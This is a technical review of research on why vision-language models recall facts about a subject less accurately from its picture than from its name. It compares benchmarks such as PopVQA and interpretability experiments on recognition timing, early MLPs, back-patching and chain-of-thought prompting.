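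## How much recall drops when the subject is shown instead of named

A model that sees a photograph of the Space Needle can get "Where is this building?" wrong for three reasons. It may not recognise the building, it may not know that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or it may recognise the building and know where it is but still fail to recall the location when shown the photograph.

Researchers first ask the model to name the subject of each picture and drop the pictures it names wrongly, so that failures to recognize the subject aren't counted as failures to recall the fact. They then ask the same factual question twice, once with the subject's name and once with the picture. Accuracy with the name shows how many of the facts the model can recall at all. If recall worked equally well from a picture, accuracy with the picture should be the same.

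### Popular people, places, paintings and logos

Cohen and colleagues built a dataset called PopVQA for this comparison. It has 15,395 entity-image pairs, of which 63.6% show celebrities, 18% landmarks, 14.6% paintings and 3.8% brand logos. They chose entities with many page views so that models would be likely to recognise them. They then turned facts from Wikidata into at least two questions per entity. "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" becomes "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" in the image version. They left out questions that the picture alone could answer, such as those about eye colour.

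| Model | Entities it named | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE (CLIP) | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE (SigLIP) | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

All five models did worse with the picture, but each was effectively tested on a different set of entities, because each could name different ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only about 6% of the entities. Logos made up 343 of the 925 it named, although they are less than 4% of the dataset, probably because a logo often includes the brand's name. Being able to read the name didn't help much with recalling facts, though. The model still lost 16.2 points on logos, compared with 20.1 on celebrities and 22.2 on landmarks.

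Qwen2-VL's overall drop is small partly because its accuracy fell for some kinds of subject and rose for others. It fell 12.5 points on celebrities but rose 16.8 points on paintings, from 27.6% with the title to 44.5% with the picture. Cohen and colleagues think seeing a painting allows better guesses. Without the paintings, the overall drop would be about 7 points.

Clothing can help too, as with the national team jersey that reveals an athlete's language. Such clues raise accuracy on pictures without the model recalling anything about the person, so the loss of recall looks smaller than it is. They can also mislead, since a model might mistake a fan in a team shirt for a player. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the size of either effect.

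When asked for the subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child, the models commonly gave the subject's own name. In those cases the model had evidently recognised the person, and the identity had reached the position where the model produces the answer, but the fact hadn't. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that too few layers remain for recall once the identity arrives. The mistake would also fit the additive account of recall from text. The question would raise the scores of people's names in general, and the picture would raise the score of this person's name, so without the fact itself, that name would score highest.

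### Fourteen models and their text-only counterparts

Venhoff and colleagues made a similar comparison with 14 models. They took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write questions such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" Each model answered 1,000 questions about subjects it could name. If a vision-language model was built from a text-only model, they measured accuracy for named subjects on the text-only model.

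| Model | With the name | With the picture | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | −18 | −43.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41% | 24% | −17 | −41.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | −11 | −36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | −16 | −36.4% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | −12 | −17.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | −5 | −13.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | −5 | −12.2% |
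| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | −2 | −6.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 71% | −4 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | −4 | −5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | −3 | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | +4 | +8.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models answered less accurately when the subject was shown instead of named. Venhoff and colleagues report only the relative change, which is easy to misread. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell 11 percentage points, from 30% to 19%, but they list the drop as 36.7% because 11 is 36.7% of 30. Pixtral-Large-124B lost slightly more points, but its relative drop is less than half as large because it started from 68%. Some of the smallest changes could be due to chance, since two points on 1,000 questions is 20 answers.

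The relative drops in the two studies are close. On PopVQA, Cohen and colleagues found drops of 39% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 43% for LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, while Venhoff and colleagues found 36.7% and 43.9%. The agreement is informative because the baselines differ. Cohen and colleagues gave both versions of the question to the same vision-language model, whereas Venhoff and colleagues compared the vision-language model with a model that had never been trained on images. If image training had made the LLaVA models forget many facts, the second comparison should have shown a clearly larger loss. The questions and subjects also differ, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

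The prompts in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark differ slightly between the text-only and vision-language models. The text-only prompt says "Consider the following entity" and gives the name, while the vision-language prompt says that the model will get an image of an entity. Both models then seem to get the same question. If that question mentions "the entity shown in the image", the text-only model has to answer a question about an image it doesn't have, which would lower its score and make the gap look smaller. The vision-language prompt also includes two worked examples, about the Eiffel Tower and Albert Einstein, but these only describe the pictures in words.

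The naming test weights the sample towards subjects that the model can name exactly, and recall may be worse for those it recognises only roughly. Pixtral-12B failed the test on about 24% of the images, and Venhoff and colleagues checked 100 of these failures by hand. Some were near misses. The model gave "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin, and named one ocean liner as another. It answered "European Union" for a hotel, apparently because of a flag on the building. A model that answers "Jackson County" could probably still identify the country, but the filter discards the question. Venhoff and colleagues saw no bias towards particular topics among the discarded images.

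### Facts the model has just recalled

On many question sets in both benchmarks, the models get more than half the answers wrong even when given the name, often because they don't know the fact. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) removed those questions by keeping only the ones where the model could name the subject and answered correctly when given both the name and the picture. They then discarded questions that the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as a black square or random pixels, because it must have guessed the answers.

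They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4o families. With the name and an uninformative image, the models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly on average. With the picture and no name, they answered 42.05%, about half as many. (Ashok and colleagues also give a decline of 58.95%. That figure seems to start from the 100% that the filter guarantees, not from 84.70%.)

The second and third filters are reasonable, but they widen this gap by favouring named subjects. When a model answers correctly by luck, the second filter keeps the question only if the prompt named the subject. The third removes questions that are easy to guess when the prompt leaves the name out.

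Many of the questions also aren't about individuals. Only one of the four datasets consists of landmarks, while the others show everyday objects, dishes and handwritten digits. For the digits, the model had to do sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", and accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%. This drop raises the average gap, although the task tests arithmetic rather than factual recall.

Rewording a question can also change its meaning. One question was "Which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska?" If a phrase such as "the object in the image" replaces "road", the question seems to ask about the particular road in the picture.

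Ashok and colleagues also looked for internal signs of what they call linking failure, in which a model recognises the subject and knows the fact but doesn't connect them. They turned the questions into multiple choice, so that the first letter of the answer showed whether it was right, and examined the last token in a LLaVA model built on Vicuna-7B. They found three signs:

- Under the logit lens, the chosen letter became likely earlier in correct answers, mostly in layers 15 to 25, and ended with a higher probability.
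- When the model answered correctly, the last token's vector was more similar to the one it produced with both the name and the picture. The difference grew towards the final layers.
- A probe on layer 20 detected failures with an accuracy of 92.55% on landmarks and up to 99.34% on digits. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 52.80% and 81.46%.

These signs may just indicate that the answer is wrong, since models often put less probability on wrong answers of any kind. The filter also explains part of the difference in similarity, because it ensures that the model nearly always answers correctly when it has both the name and the picture. A correct answer from the picture alone is therefore nearly always the same letter as the answer from both, while a wrong one is a different letter, so the vectors in the last layers have to differ more when the answer is wrong. To show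 that the signs are specific to linking failure, one would have to compare these errors with errors about facts the model doesn't know, which the filter removed.

### Newer models often fail at recognition

Min and colleagues tested four recent reasoning models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a dataset of questions about pictured entities, and didn't filter out subjects that the models couldn't name. Another language model read each wrong answer with its reasoning and judged that, on average, the tested models had mistaken the subject for something else in 76.3% of their errors. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

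These figures imply that about 65% of all errors came from failing to recognise a subject whose fact the model could recall. At most 24% could be the kind of error that the earlier studies measured, where the model recognises the subject but still gets the fact wrong. Those studies removed recognition errors before they started, so their results are consistent with these. These models can also write the subject's name in their reasoning and then recall the fact from text, so the test is weak evidence about recall directly from image tokens.

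An experiment with further training also suggests that recognition matters for recall. Min and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B only to name pictured subjects, none of which appeared in the tests. Their accuracy on factual questions rose by an average of 2.0 and 1.6 points, respectively, across three datasets.

Their results also raise a doubt about the naming filter. Qwen3.5-9B named the subject correctly in about 43% of its attempts on 2,264 images, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 693 images, or 31%. So nearly three in ten of its correct names came from images that it got wrong at least once. Cohen, Venhoff and Ashok and their colleagues each relied on a single naming test with its own prompt. Some of the models may have named a subject there and then failed to recognise it when the question was about a fact, in which case part of the measured drop is still a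 failure of recognition. (Min and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, which makes recognition look less stable than it would with the most likely answer each time.)

A model can also answer correctly without recognizing the subject. On the ViQuAE images, Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly but named only 41.6% of the subjects. For at least 14% of the questions, it must have answered correctly about a subject it couldn't reliably name, perhaps by using the wording of the question or a general impression of the picture.

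Larger models don't necessarily have a smaller gap. Nikandrou and colleagues found that models were about 8 to 28 points less accurate on factual questions about culture-specific things when given a picture instead of the name, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, accuracy at matching names to descriptions rose by about 29 points, but recognition from images rose by only 11. For Qwen3-VL, the gains were 21 and less than 2 points. Textual knowledge evidently improves more with size than the ability to recognise its subjects in images. *Tanawpamana* (2026) reports that models also locate Philippine heritage sites more reliably from a site's name than from its image. The paper suggests that models hold much of their geographic knowledge as associations between words, but failing to recognise the sites could produce the same result.

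### Sorting the errors

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted errors by cause instead of filtering them out. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about plants and animals. They had already removed any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image. The remaining questions went through up to three steps:

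1. Ask whether the picture shows the true subject, and then whether it shows each of three others of the same type. Unless the model says yes to the true name and no to the rest, the subject is an **unknown entity**.
2. If the model recognises the subject, ask the original question. A correct answer ends the procedure.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the subject's name in the question and the picture still present. If the model now gets it right, the error is an **unrecallable fact**. If not, it is an **unknown fact**.

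On PopVQA, unknown entities accounted for 9.2–22.7% of the questions, depending on the model, unrecallable facts for 14.4–21.0%, and unknown facts for 36.8–37.7%. Unknown facts were more common for plants and animals, at 50.7–63.8%. So missing knowledge was usually the largest problem in this test, unlike in Min and colleagues'.

Part of the reason is that the recognition test is much easier than naming the subject. A model only has to agree that a picture shows Mukden Palace, for example, and it would pass one time in 16 by answering at random. These models would therefore have failed to name some of the subjects they "recognised". Vo and colleagues also warn that a model can pass the test even if it identifies the subject too coarsely to answer the question.

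Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome before the model began its answer. The best probe for telling unrecallable facts from unknown ones had an average score of 53.5, barely above the 49.8 expected by chance. (The score is the area under a precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100.) Probes were far better at predicting whether the answer would be right, scoring 62.7 when chance would give 29.6. This supports the suspicion that Ashok and colleagues' probe detected wrong answers in general. But Vo and colleagues used different models, and their probes could have missed a signal.

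### One model, several different losses

An invented example shows how much the figures depend on what a study counts. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about pictures and recognises the subject in 60. With the name, it could answer half the questions about recognised subjects and half of those about the others, or 50 in all. From the pictures it answers 20, all about subjects it recognises and facts it knows. The approaches would then describe this one model as follows:

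| What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All questions, with the name and then the picture | 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points |
| Recognised subjects only, as in Cohen and colleagues | 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 points |
| The same drop in relative terms, as in Venhoff and colleagues | 33% |
| Recognised subjects and known facts, as in Ashok and colleagues | 100% to 67% |
| Share of errors due to recognition, as in Min and colleagues | 40 of 80 errors, or 50% |
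| Unrecallable facts among all questions, as in Vo and colleagues | 10% |

Real results can differ even more. In Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma-3-12B scored 40% both when the subject was named and when it was shown, which suggests no loss. On PopVQA, Vo and colleagues found that Gemma answered 34.9% of the questions from the picture, and that every model could answer at least another 14.4% from the name but not from the picture. Gemma therefore failed from the picture on at least 29% of the questions it could answer from the name or the picture.

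The two studies use different datasets and recognition tests, and they also calculate the drop differently. Venhoff and colleagues report the net change in accuracy. If Gemma got 80 questions right only with the name and another 80 right only with the picture, accuracy would stay at 40%. Vo and colleagues count only the questions that the model gets wrong with the picture and right with the name, since they never ask the named version of a question it has already answered correctly. They also give the model a second try at every question it got wrong, and a second try can succeed for reasons unrelated to the name. Repeating the original question in different words, still without the name, would show how often that happens.

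## Whether the subject is recognised too late to use the early layers

The two-hop account is one explanation for the gap in recall between names and pictures. A model must recognise the tower before it can look up the tower's location. If recognition takes too many layers, processing has already passed the layers that could have supplied the location.

### Two hops in text

The account comes from research on text prompts that don't name their subject directly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to identify John Lennon from the song, then Yoko Ono as his spouse. They left out prompts that a model could complete by a shortcut, for instance if it also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

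To find where each step happens, they inserted a vector from the prompt into a second prompt that gets the model to describe the person or thing the vector represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer (Lennon) first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the word "Imagine", and the final answer (Ono) at layer 16.9, at the last token. The method found the intermediate answer at that word in only about half of the prompts that the model completed correctly, so these averages leave out many cases.

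This order suggests why some prompts fail. If the second step only starts in the middle layers, the model has to retrieve the second fact from the upper layers, which may not store it. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer to the same token in an earlier layer and let the model continue, which gave the vector another pass through the earlier layers. Across six models, this corrected the answers to 32–66% of the prompts that a model had got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

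These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a prompt as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and they don't report how often arbitrary changes to the vector would produce the right answer at least once in that many attempts.

Models also don't always finish one step before starting the next. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on four-step questions, the longest they tested, Llama 3 8B's final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). They suggest that early layers recall many related things at once, and that attention later selects among them. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions, which are the closest equivalent to a question about a photograph.

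### Too few layers, or the wrong ones

Researchers have used the two-hop idea in two ways to explain failures with photographs. Cohen and colleagues propose that the model has a fixed number of layers, and recognising the subject uses so many that too few remain to recall the fact.

Venhoff and colleagues propose instead that the model bypasses the early MLPs, which store the facts it needs. These MLPs respond only to a vector that already represents the subject in a suitable form, and they never receive one if it first forms in the middle layers.

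Suppose a backbone has 100 layers, stores its facts in the first 20 and recognises the tower at layer 30. It still has 70 layers left, but none of them stores the tower's location. Adding more layers of the same kind at the top would help a model that had too few layers left after recognising the tower, but it wouldn't help this one.

### Swapping one pictured subject for another

Cohen and colleagues measured up to which layer the image tokens determine the subject a model names. They asked the model to name the subjects of two photographs, then copied all the image tokens from one run into the other at a single layer. The model named the subject of the inserted photograph when the copying was done at an early layer, but named the original subject when it was done at a late layer, because by then the information it needed had already left the image tokens.

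In the three models, which all have 32 layers, the answer switched at about layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 17 in the SigLIP version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in the CLIP version. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, swaps at any layer up to 14 always produced the inserted subject, even when the two subjects were of different kinds. For example, the model could process a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James for 13 layers, receive the image tokens of the Spotify logo at the next layer, and answer "Spotify".

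An attention knockout in the same model also pointed to the middle layers. Blocking the text's attention to the image in the last third of the layers had little effect, but blocking it from the middle layers to the last left the model unable to name subjects. Blocking it from the first layer upwards had a more gradual effect. In one photograph, the model still named LeBron James when attention was blocked up to layer 10, but with the block extended to layer 19 it described a man in a yellow shirt who appeared to be a basketball player.

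These experiments show when the text positions get the decisive information, but recognition may happen earlier. The image tokens might identify James from the start, even if the model makes little use of that information until layer 15. Cohen and colleagues call the switching layer an upper bound on recognition. They consider whether the model recognises the subject and retrieves facts about it in parallel over many layers, or finishes recognising the subject before it starts retrieving facts. The swaps can't distinguish these possibilities, because information from the inserted photograph could override earlier information in either case. The prompts also asked only for a name, so a question about a fact might draw on the image at different layers.

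Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that image tokens need little processing in the backbone and that the model reads them late. When they copied the image tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the 18-layer PaliGemma, the output hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.20). Doing the same with text tokens changed it drastically (34.23). But the output would also hardly change in the image test if the last layers made almost no use of the image tokens. They also prompted the model to count objects, not to recall a fact.

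### Subjects that the model can identify early

If a shortage of layers causes the recall gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects that a model recognises early. Cohen and colleagues checked this with their freezing experiment, counting a subject as identified early if LLaVA-MORE could still name it when the image tokens stopped changing before layer 5.

| Model | Identified | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
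|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE (CLIP) | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| LLaVA-MORE (CLIP) | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE (SigLIP) | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE (SigLIP) | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

In percentage points, the drop was slightly larger for the subjects identified early, the opposite of the prediction. Models also answered more accurately about those subjects when the question named them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models identify well-known subjects sooner, not that early identification helps recall. They suggest that the image tokens contain the subject's identity early on, but that it reaches the question tokens too late to be useful.

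The last column, which isn't in the paper, makes the result less clear. It gives the loss as a share of accuracy with the name, because a model that knows more facts about a subject has more accuracy to lose. By this measure, the loss was three to six points smaller for subjects identified early, as the explanation predicts. But the difference is small, and the models still lost more than 40% of their accuracy on those subjects, so identifying the subject early evidently isn't enough for good recall.

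However, the split doesn't show when the models normally recognise a subject. Even with the image tokens frozen, most of the recognition may still happen in the question tokens at layer 17. "Identified early" therefore means only that the image tokens contain enough information early on. A model that is slow to use that information could still have too few layers left.

### What the probes measure

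Venhoff and colleagues used probes to find the layer at which models recognise the subject of an image. They took 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each one. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the class from the model's internal vectors. In the three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer.

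They conclude that the LLaVA models recognise the subject too late for the early MLPs. But they probed only the question tokens, so the results may just show when information about the class reaches those tokens. The early probes did poorly in LLaVA-MORE, among other models, yet in the freezing experiment it could often name a subject from unprocessed image tokens. Both results make sense if the subject's identity is in the image tokens from the start and moves to the question tokens later.

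The classes are also categories, such as breeds of dog, and identifying an individual landmark may take more processing.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that the middle layers of three vision-language models encoded answers that the models didn't give. Patching whole layers suggested that this information was only correlated with the models' behaviour. The early success of the probes in Gemma and Qwen therefore doesn't establish that these models' early MLPs use the subject's identity.

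### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

If the LLaVA models fail because they bypass the early MLPs, supplying the outputs of those MLPs should correct some of their answers. For each of three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the text-only backbone answered correctly from the name and the LLaVA model answered incorrectly from the picture. Their method works as follows:

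1. Run the backbone on the question with the subject's name, and save the early MLP outputs at the tokens of the name.
2. For each possible starting position in the LLaVA model's prompt, use gradients to estimate how much inserting those outputs there would move the model towards the backbone's answer.
3. Insert the outputs at the position with the highest estimate and let the model answer the question.

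This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching, which moved LLaVA's own image tokens from later layers to earlier ones, corrected 13%.

Venhoff and colleagues regard this as strong causal evidence that the LLaVA models lack the early MLP outputs. The results do show that these models can use such outputs when given them, so the later part of recall must still work to some extent. They are weaker evidence about why the outputs are missing. The backbone has already processed the name "Space Needle", so its MLP outputs may contain "Seattle" itself. Inserting them would then give LLaVA the answer, which could help whether the model had recognised the tower too late, represented it in a form that the MLPs don't respond to, or failed for some other reason.

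The comparison with random positions also isn't quite fair. The gradient search finds the position that most favours the backbone's answer, which is always correct in this test, so the method, unlike the random baseline, uses the correct answer to decide where to insert the outputs. Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model, which probably raises the 35% somewhat. Running the same search with MLP outputs for a different subject would show how much of the improvement depends on facts about the right subject.

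Back-patching is closer to a test of timing, because it uses only information that LLaVA extracted from the picture. If late recognition were the whole problem, a second pass through the early layers should have corrected more than 13% of the answers. But the choice of layers makes this a weak test. In the 13-billion-parameter model, back-patching moved image tokens from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23, so the tokens never returned to the earliest MLPs. In the other two models, the tokens came from layers 6–16, where the subject may not yet have been in a usable form.

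### Different components for names and pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models handle the same task in text and in images, then tested back-patching over a much wider range of layers. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, including factual recall (for example, "Which country is this landmark in?"). For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance.

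The circuits for text and images shared only 18% of their components on average. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped components between the two circuits. Swapping those at the question tokens or the last token made little difference, so these components seem to function equivalently even though they differ. But swapping those that process the subject, at the name or image tokens, was no better than using random components.

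This complicates Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma-3-12B uses the same recall mechanism for names and pictures. They found that early-layer MLPs were important for both, but they scored whole layers, while Nikankin and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads. The model can use the same layer for a name and a picture without activating the same neurons, and one set of neurons may not be able to retrieve a fact that the other can.

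For back-patching, Nikankin and colleagues moved image tokens from many different later layers to many different earlier ones and kept the best combination for each task. Accuracy with images rose by 4.6 points on average over the five tasks, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Factual recall improved much less:

| Model | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture | Gain from back-patching | Share of the gap closed |
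|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 13% |

Even these small gains may have little to do with recognition. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, which should benefit only from the extra computation. For over half of the layer combinations, this improved factual recall accuracy in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3 more than back-patching the image did. Back-patching the image tokens repeatedly, which gives them still more processing, lowered accuracy in nearly every case. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors becoming less and less like those the model processed in training.

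These results count against the simplest form of either explanation, in which the image tokens only need another pass through the earlier layers. But Nikankin and colleagues don't report checking whether the models could name the subjects, so part of the gap may come from failed recognition, which back-patching might not fix. They also suggest that identifying a pictured subject may require more processing at the question tokens, in which case back-patching the image tokens would target the wrong positions.

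### Late recognition without a bypass

A model can be slow to recognise a subject and still use the MLPs at the image tokens to recall facts about it. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) provides evidence of this from experiments that gave models false information. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then name or show the tower and ask where it is. The experiments used only subjects the model could identify and facts it could recall without the false statement.

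The models often accepted the false statement when given the subject's name and relied on their stored knowledge when given a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2.2% of the time with the name and 83.0% of the time with the picture. Most of the other models had a similar bias, though its size varied greatly, and Gemma-3-27B had little.

Paraselli and colleagues then disabled the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. When the subject was a picture, this moved the answers towards the false statement. The MLPs with the largest effect were the early ones in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and those in layers 9 to 14 in Ministral-3-8B. When the subject was a name, the effect was much smaller, but stopping the name's tokens from attending to the false statement made the stored answer much more likely, mostly through the MLPs.

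They conclude that the MLPs promote the stored fact for both names and pictures. When the subject is a name, early attention to the false statement suppresses this process. The model recognises a pictured subject too late for this suppression, so the MLPs supply the fact as usual. Moving image tokens from later layers to the first layer made the models accept the false statement about as often as they did with a name.

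It seems odd that early MLPs could retrieve a fact about a subject that the model hasn't yet recognised. In the early layers, the image tokens may resemble the subject closely enough to trigger the MLPs, but not yet closely enough for attention to match them with the written words "Eiffel Tower". This would also help to reconcile the results with Venhoff and colleagues' probes, which showed no delay in Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

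A simpler explanation for part of the result is that disabling MLPs at the image tokens stops the model from recognising the tower, which leaves it with only the false statement to use. None of the three models is a LLaVA model, so the experiment doesn't show whether LLaVA bypasses its early MLPs.

### Writing the name before the answer

A model can avoid the problem by naming the subject before it answers. Once it has written "Space Needle", those words enter the backbone at the first layer, as if the user had typed them. The early MLPs can then add facts at "Needle", and attention can carry "Seattle" to the position where the model writes the answer. Because the name comes after the question, attention can also bring information from the question to the name's tokens, which it can't do for the image tokens that come before the question.

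Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning. They told the models to describe the image, identify the subject, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. The text-only backbones also had to summarise what they knew before answering. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for some of the models:

| Model | With the name | With the picture | Gap in points |
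|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 41% → 45% | 36% → 48% | 5 → −3 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% → 72% | 56% → 71% | 12 → 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% → 45% | 28% → 37% | 16 → 8 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% → 46% | 23% → 28% | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% → 35% | 19% → 18% | 11 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% → 35% | 28% → 43% | 2 → −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% → 41% | 40% → 46% | 0 → −5 |

Reasoning closed most or all of the gap in the Pixtral models and half of it in LLaVA-1.5-13B. It didn't narrow the gap in LLaVA-MORE, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with it. Venhoff and colleagues say the prompt often made this model's answers less structured.

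The improvements fit the two-hop account, but they don't show which form of it is right, because a written name both gets the full depth of the network and passes through the early MLPs. The account is also not the only explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points although its original gap was only 2, so reasoning must have helped with something besides that gap. Comparing these results with those from reasoning that describes the picture without naming the subject would show how much the name contributes.

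Reasoning can also help with recognition. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led four recent models to the wrong subject and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. The distinctive detail still added 7.2 points when inserted after a wrong guess. The study used only subjects that the models sometimes named correctly, so the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't always use it. In a model that reasons like this, recognition can continue over many written words rather than having to finish within one pass through the layers.

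Asking for reasoning doesn't reliably remove differences between words and pictures, though. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in prompts with matching pictures and found that reasoning models lost less accuracy than others, but that prompting strategies didn't reduce the loss. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment, chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the difference between names and pictures by 11 points in Gemma-3-12B and widened it slightly in the other two models. A more controlled approach is to have the model name the subject and then ask the question again with that name in it. Vo and colleagues use this to help with facts that a model knows but can't recall from the picture, although it works only if the model gets the name right.

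### Why Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL differ from LLaVA

Venhoff and colleagues suggest that training explains why Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have an early site at the image tokens and the LLaVA models don't. Gemma and Qwen had far more multimodal training. That training could have adapted the encoder and projector to produce vectors that the early MLPs respond to, or adapted the MLPs to respond to the vectors they receive.

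This is plausible, but no one has shown that the amount of training is the cause. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL also differ from the LLaVA models in their encoders, backbones and data. Cohen and colleagues mention another possible factor, which is that the training of Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the Qwen family, also updated the image encoder.

Ko and colleagues found MLP effects at the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B after fine-tuning it on invented people, so these effects don't always require trillions of tokens of training. But that model learned its facts with the photographs present. Large-scale training may still be necessary for a picture to retrieve facts that the backbone learned from text. Researchers could test this by training one model design on increasing amounts of image data and checking at each stage whether the early site has appeared and whether the recall gap has narrowed.
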